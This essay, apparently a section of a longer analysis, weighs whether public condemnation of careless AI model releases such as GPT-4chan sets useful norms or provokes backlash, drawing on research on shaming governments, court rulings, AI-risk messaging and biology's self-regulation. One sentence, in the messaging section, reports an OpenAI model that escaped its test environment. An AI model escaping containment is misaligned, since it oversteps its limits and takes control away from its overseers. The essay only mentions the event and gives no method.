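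Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. By the same logic, signatories already famous as campaigners should lose little trust over a condemnation, while those whose reputation for neutrality made their signatures valuable should lose the most.

However, condemning a careless release is far less partisan than endorsing a presidential candidate. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. A statement about how to release models is closer to that kind of advocacy. Zhang also questioned people only once, so the lost trust may have returned within weeks.

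### Shaming governments

Human rights groups have publicly condemned governments for decades, so researchers have far more cases to study there than in AI. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She recorded criticism by Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, and compared it with each government's later record on political rights and political terror, which includes killing, torture and forced disappearance. Her comparison accounted for earlier abuses, wealth, population, war and democracy.

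Terror rarely fell after criticism and sometimes rose. For each additional source of criticism, a country's torture score was slightly worse the next year, higher by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 2. Political rights tended to improve, though the evidence for this is weaker than Hafner-Burton's summary suggests. The improvement was not statistically significant in her main calculations, and was only marginally significant when she adjusted for how critics choose their targets.

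Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the mixed result. A government can call an election or pass a law more easily than it can control its police and prison guards, and some rulers call the election their critics wanted and then use violence to win it. X's response to the Grok scandal was a far milder example of partial reform. X restricted the images Grok posted in public, but people could still make similar ones privately. Judging whether a condemnation worked therefore requires looking at the developer's other conduct too.

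Countries that had ratified human rights treaties did not respond better to criticism than countries that had not. This is discouraging for people who hope voluntary commitments will make AI companies easier to shame. But critics may have targeted governments that were about to become more violent anyway, and Hafner-Burton reports that terror followed criticism without claiming that criticism caused it.

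The effect of shaming also depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. Terman makes this argument about governments in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, where she finds that shaming often provokes resistance and makes abuses worse. According to UChicago News's summary, politicians can easily condemn an adversary and even benefit from it at home, but the adversary is unlikely to listen. An ally has more influence, but governments criticise allies less because doing so puts trade or security at risk. In Public Seminar, Terman gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who in 2014 proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after a Chinese dissident. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's address become "Snowden Street".

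Outside critics can also get in the way of people already working on a case. In 2002 a court in northern Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning. A Nigerian women's group filed an appeal and asked foreign organisations for specific kinds of help. openDemocracy's *Backlash* uses the wave of Western campaigning that followed to illustrate the hazards of shaming from abroad. However, openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming*, which draws on data about more than 400 activities by human rights organisations, concludes that shaming can change a state's conduct with the right partners and conditions. Snyder (2019) judged the evidence on shaming mixed and the theory behind it even weaker.

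AI developers should be easier to influence than governments, because they have no police force and usually need a host, customers or staff. But Terman's point about relationships probably applies to them too. A professor who condemns a stranger risks little and has little influence. An engineer who criticises an employer, like the Google employees who objected to Project Maven, risks a job and may be hard to replace.

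### What onlookers learn

Human rights research mostly measures how the accused government responds. The argument about precedent depends more on how everyone else responds, and there is better evidence about that. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) asked whether an institution can change what people believe about each other. Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes an experiment in which some participants read an invented expert opinion that the court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, while others read that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought support for gay marriage was more common and supported it more themselves.

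Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the real ruling in June 2015. Afterwards, participants believed that more Americans supported gay marriage, but their own opinions had not changed. Because norms depend on such beliefs about other people, a public condemnation could similarly strengthen a norm against careless releases without changing anyone's own opinion. However, Tankard and Paluck did not measure whether participants' behavior changed.

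An authority can also fail to move perceptions the way it wants. Paluck's laboratory was following about 3,000 people in May 2022, when a leaked draft showed that the Supreme Court was about to end the constitutional right to abortion. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, these people came to believe that more Americans supported legal abortion, the opposite of what the draft implied. The change was half as large as the one after the marriage ruling. The researchers suspect that people paid more attention to the protests than to the court.

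A public condemnation could backfire if a developer's fans respond more loudly than the signatories, because onlookers may conclude that the field approves of the release. It may also never reach onlookers. Many people who watched Kilcher's video about GPT-4chan presumably never learned of the statement against him.

Some groups may also resent a rule that others impose on them. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalized same-sex marriage themselves. Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards. Perrin, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Effects of the US Supreme Court’s Same-Sex Marriage Decision*, found a similar reaction among conservatives in a much smaller sample of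 407 adults. The 15 states differed from the others in many ways, so the federal ruling may not fully explain the rise. Eric Hehman, a co-author of the state study, suspected that the reaction had since faded.

These studies suggest that one public decision can persuade most people that a norm has support while making a minority more opposed to it. An open letter would probably have weaker effects of both kinds, because its signatories have neither the Supreme Court's authority nor its power to change the law. Hobbyists may react to a letter from professors as people in those 15 states reacted to a decision from Washington. A statement by other hobbyists, such as people who run popular forums or make widely used free models, would avoid some of that resentment.

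### Do warnings about AI turn people against each other?

Critics of extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", think the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the same complaint and called such warnings fearmongering. If the critics are right, any group that condemns one danger takes attention away from another.

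Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about problems such as bias and misinformation, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

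One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The larger third experiment did not show this drop, so the second result may have been due to chance.

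The experiments can't show whether warnings distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Although a person can worry about two dangers at once, officials have limited time, and work on one danger takes time away from the other.

Other experiments suggest that arguments about AI do not yet polarise the public as many political arguments do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic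 one lowered it by 2.6 points. People responded more to the statement that contradicted their earlier views, so the two sides moved closer together.

Battiston and colleagues also invited participants to sign one of three petitions. Almost 43% said they would, but only about 3% did, which is a reason not to rely on what people in surveys say they will do. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition. Moderates were apparently willing to take a public position, though signing an online petition takes less courage than disagreeing with one's colleagues.

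Campaigners can probably avoid some conflict by choosing their message carefully. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. In their test with 1,063 respondents, which the Centre for Future Generations summarises, messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to both conservatives and liberals. The story began with present problems such as harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and then turned to future catastrophes. This is weak evidence because it comes from only a few focus groups.

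American opinion of AI may become more partisan. In early 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Of all the issues in the survey, the parties disagreed least about who would handle AI regulation better. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies had moved far apart since 2024, when they were roughly the same. If this continues, people may start to see condemning an AI company as supporting a party, and the signatories could lose trust as *Nature* did.

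All these surveys questioned the public, but a condemnation is meant mainly for developers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to that audience by surveying 111 AI experts. They tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Field describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer". The 87 experts who got that far in the survey each read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and none of the texts significantly changed their views. With only about 22 readers for each text, the survey could easily have missed a modest change. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed never replied.

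The experts agreed on more than the name-calling suggests. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Newcomers may be easier to influence than experts. At a public event at Harvard, 60% of people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the arguments they heard were about AI in general.

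Researchers could test this more directly by showing graduate students an account of a careless release, including a condemnation for half of the students, and asking them all what they think their colleagues would accept. A year later, the researchers could check how the students had released their own models.

### Recombinant DNA and gene-edited babies

Rob Reich, who co-wrote the condemnation of GPT-4chan, argued in a talk that government regulation of AI was premature and that developers should police themselves, according to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*. His model was how biologists handled CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, organised scientists to agree on voluntary limits. Journals promised not to publish work that broke the agreement, and scientific bodies promised to exclude offenders from conferences.

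The Bulwark describes the agreed rule as a ban on experiments on human embryos, but the usual rule was narrower. Most scientists objected to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2016 the British regulator licensed a laboratory to edit embryos for research, provided nobody implanted them. Liang and Reich later drew a similar distinction between training a toxic model and deploying it on people.

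In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment. His university dismissed him, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

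The norm did not prevent the experiment. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and some privately advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. Condemnation came too late to protect the twins, as it did for the users of 4chan. The condemnation of He may have helped bring about the Chinese law, as supporters of precedent would hope. But nobody can say how much it deterred other scientists, because they also saw He go to prison. When the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

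The rules on recombinant DNA had institutional support too. The recommendations of the 1975 Asilomar conference were voluntary, but the following year the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, turned them into guidelines. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its federal funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost research grants and resigned as head of his division.

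| Support for the norm | Recombinant DNA | Gene-edited babies | Releasing an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders' rules | Federal grants at risk | Many funders refuse to pay | Often no outside funder |
| Permission beforehand | University safety committee | Ethics review, and in some countries a licence | Usually none |
| Criminal law | Little at first | Yes, in some countries | Generally no crime in the release itself |
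| What the work requires | A laboratory | A fertility clinic and willing patients | Computers, often rented or free |

AI developers don't need most of the institutions that supported biology's norms. Kilcher needed no grant, committee or clinic to make GPT-4chan. California's SB 53 covers only developers of the most powerful models, so it wouldn't apply to someone like him. Public condemnation therefore has to achieve more on its own in AI than in biology.

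Hosts can refuse a model much as journals refuse a paper, though a developer can find another host more easily than an author can find another journal. Companies that give away computing power could also act like funders. Google gave it to both Leahy and the Brown students who copied GPT-2, and could have required a safety review before publication. This would work only while people needed the free computing power.

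### One man or a company

The guidelines on recombinant DNA bound scientists with federal grants but not private companies. Companies followed them voluntarily, though some local governments later made them compulsory. A precedent in AI could also apply unevenly. Hundreds of researchers condemned Kilcher by name for what his bots had posted. The sexualised images of women that Grok posted far outnumbered the bots' posts, but the pressure that changed Grok came mainly from regulators and national governments.

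There are reasons to treat individuals and companies differently. Regulators can fine a large company, while no one supervised Kilcher. Blame is also easier to assign when one person made every decision. But a company's release usually reaches more people, and the company has lawyers and a press office to defend it. An individual has only a personal reputation, and a condemnation stays online under the person's name, with no fixed end like that of He Jiankui's prison sentence.

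The signatories' own interests make this harder to justify. Some of those who condemned Kilcher worked for large AI companies, and criticizing their employers would have been riskier for them. That doesn't make their complaint wrong, but newcomers who see researchers condemn only outsiders may conclude that they should join a large company before taking risks. A fair precedent would apply to everyone, regardless of employer. The rule against passing off bots as people does so as written, but signatories would have to be willing to enforce it against their own companies.

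### When each argument holds

Condemnation is most likely to divide people when the critics and the accused already belong to opposing groups, and when the critics attack a person's character or take a party's side. Critics who start with a private request lose little if the release is reversible and the developer is willing to talk. They also avoid drawing attention to a model that few people have noticed.

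To set a useful precedent, a public condemnation needs a rule that people can state in a sentence and signatories whom the next developer regards as colleagues. The precedent is much more likely to last if a host, funder or legislator adopts the rule, because newcomers will then encounter it even if they never read the condemnation.

When public condemnation deters some developers but provokes others, whether it helps overall depends on how the models are released. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model. A condemnation lowers that chance to 2% for 19 of them but provokes the other, whose chance rises to 50%. The average number of releases falls from 1 to 0.88, which is an improvement if the models are hosted and each does limited damage. But the chance of at least one release rises from 64% to 66%, so the condemnation makes things slightly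 worse if one set of open weights is enough to cause the harm.
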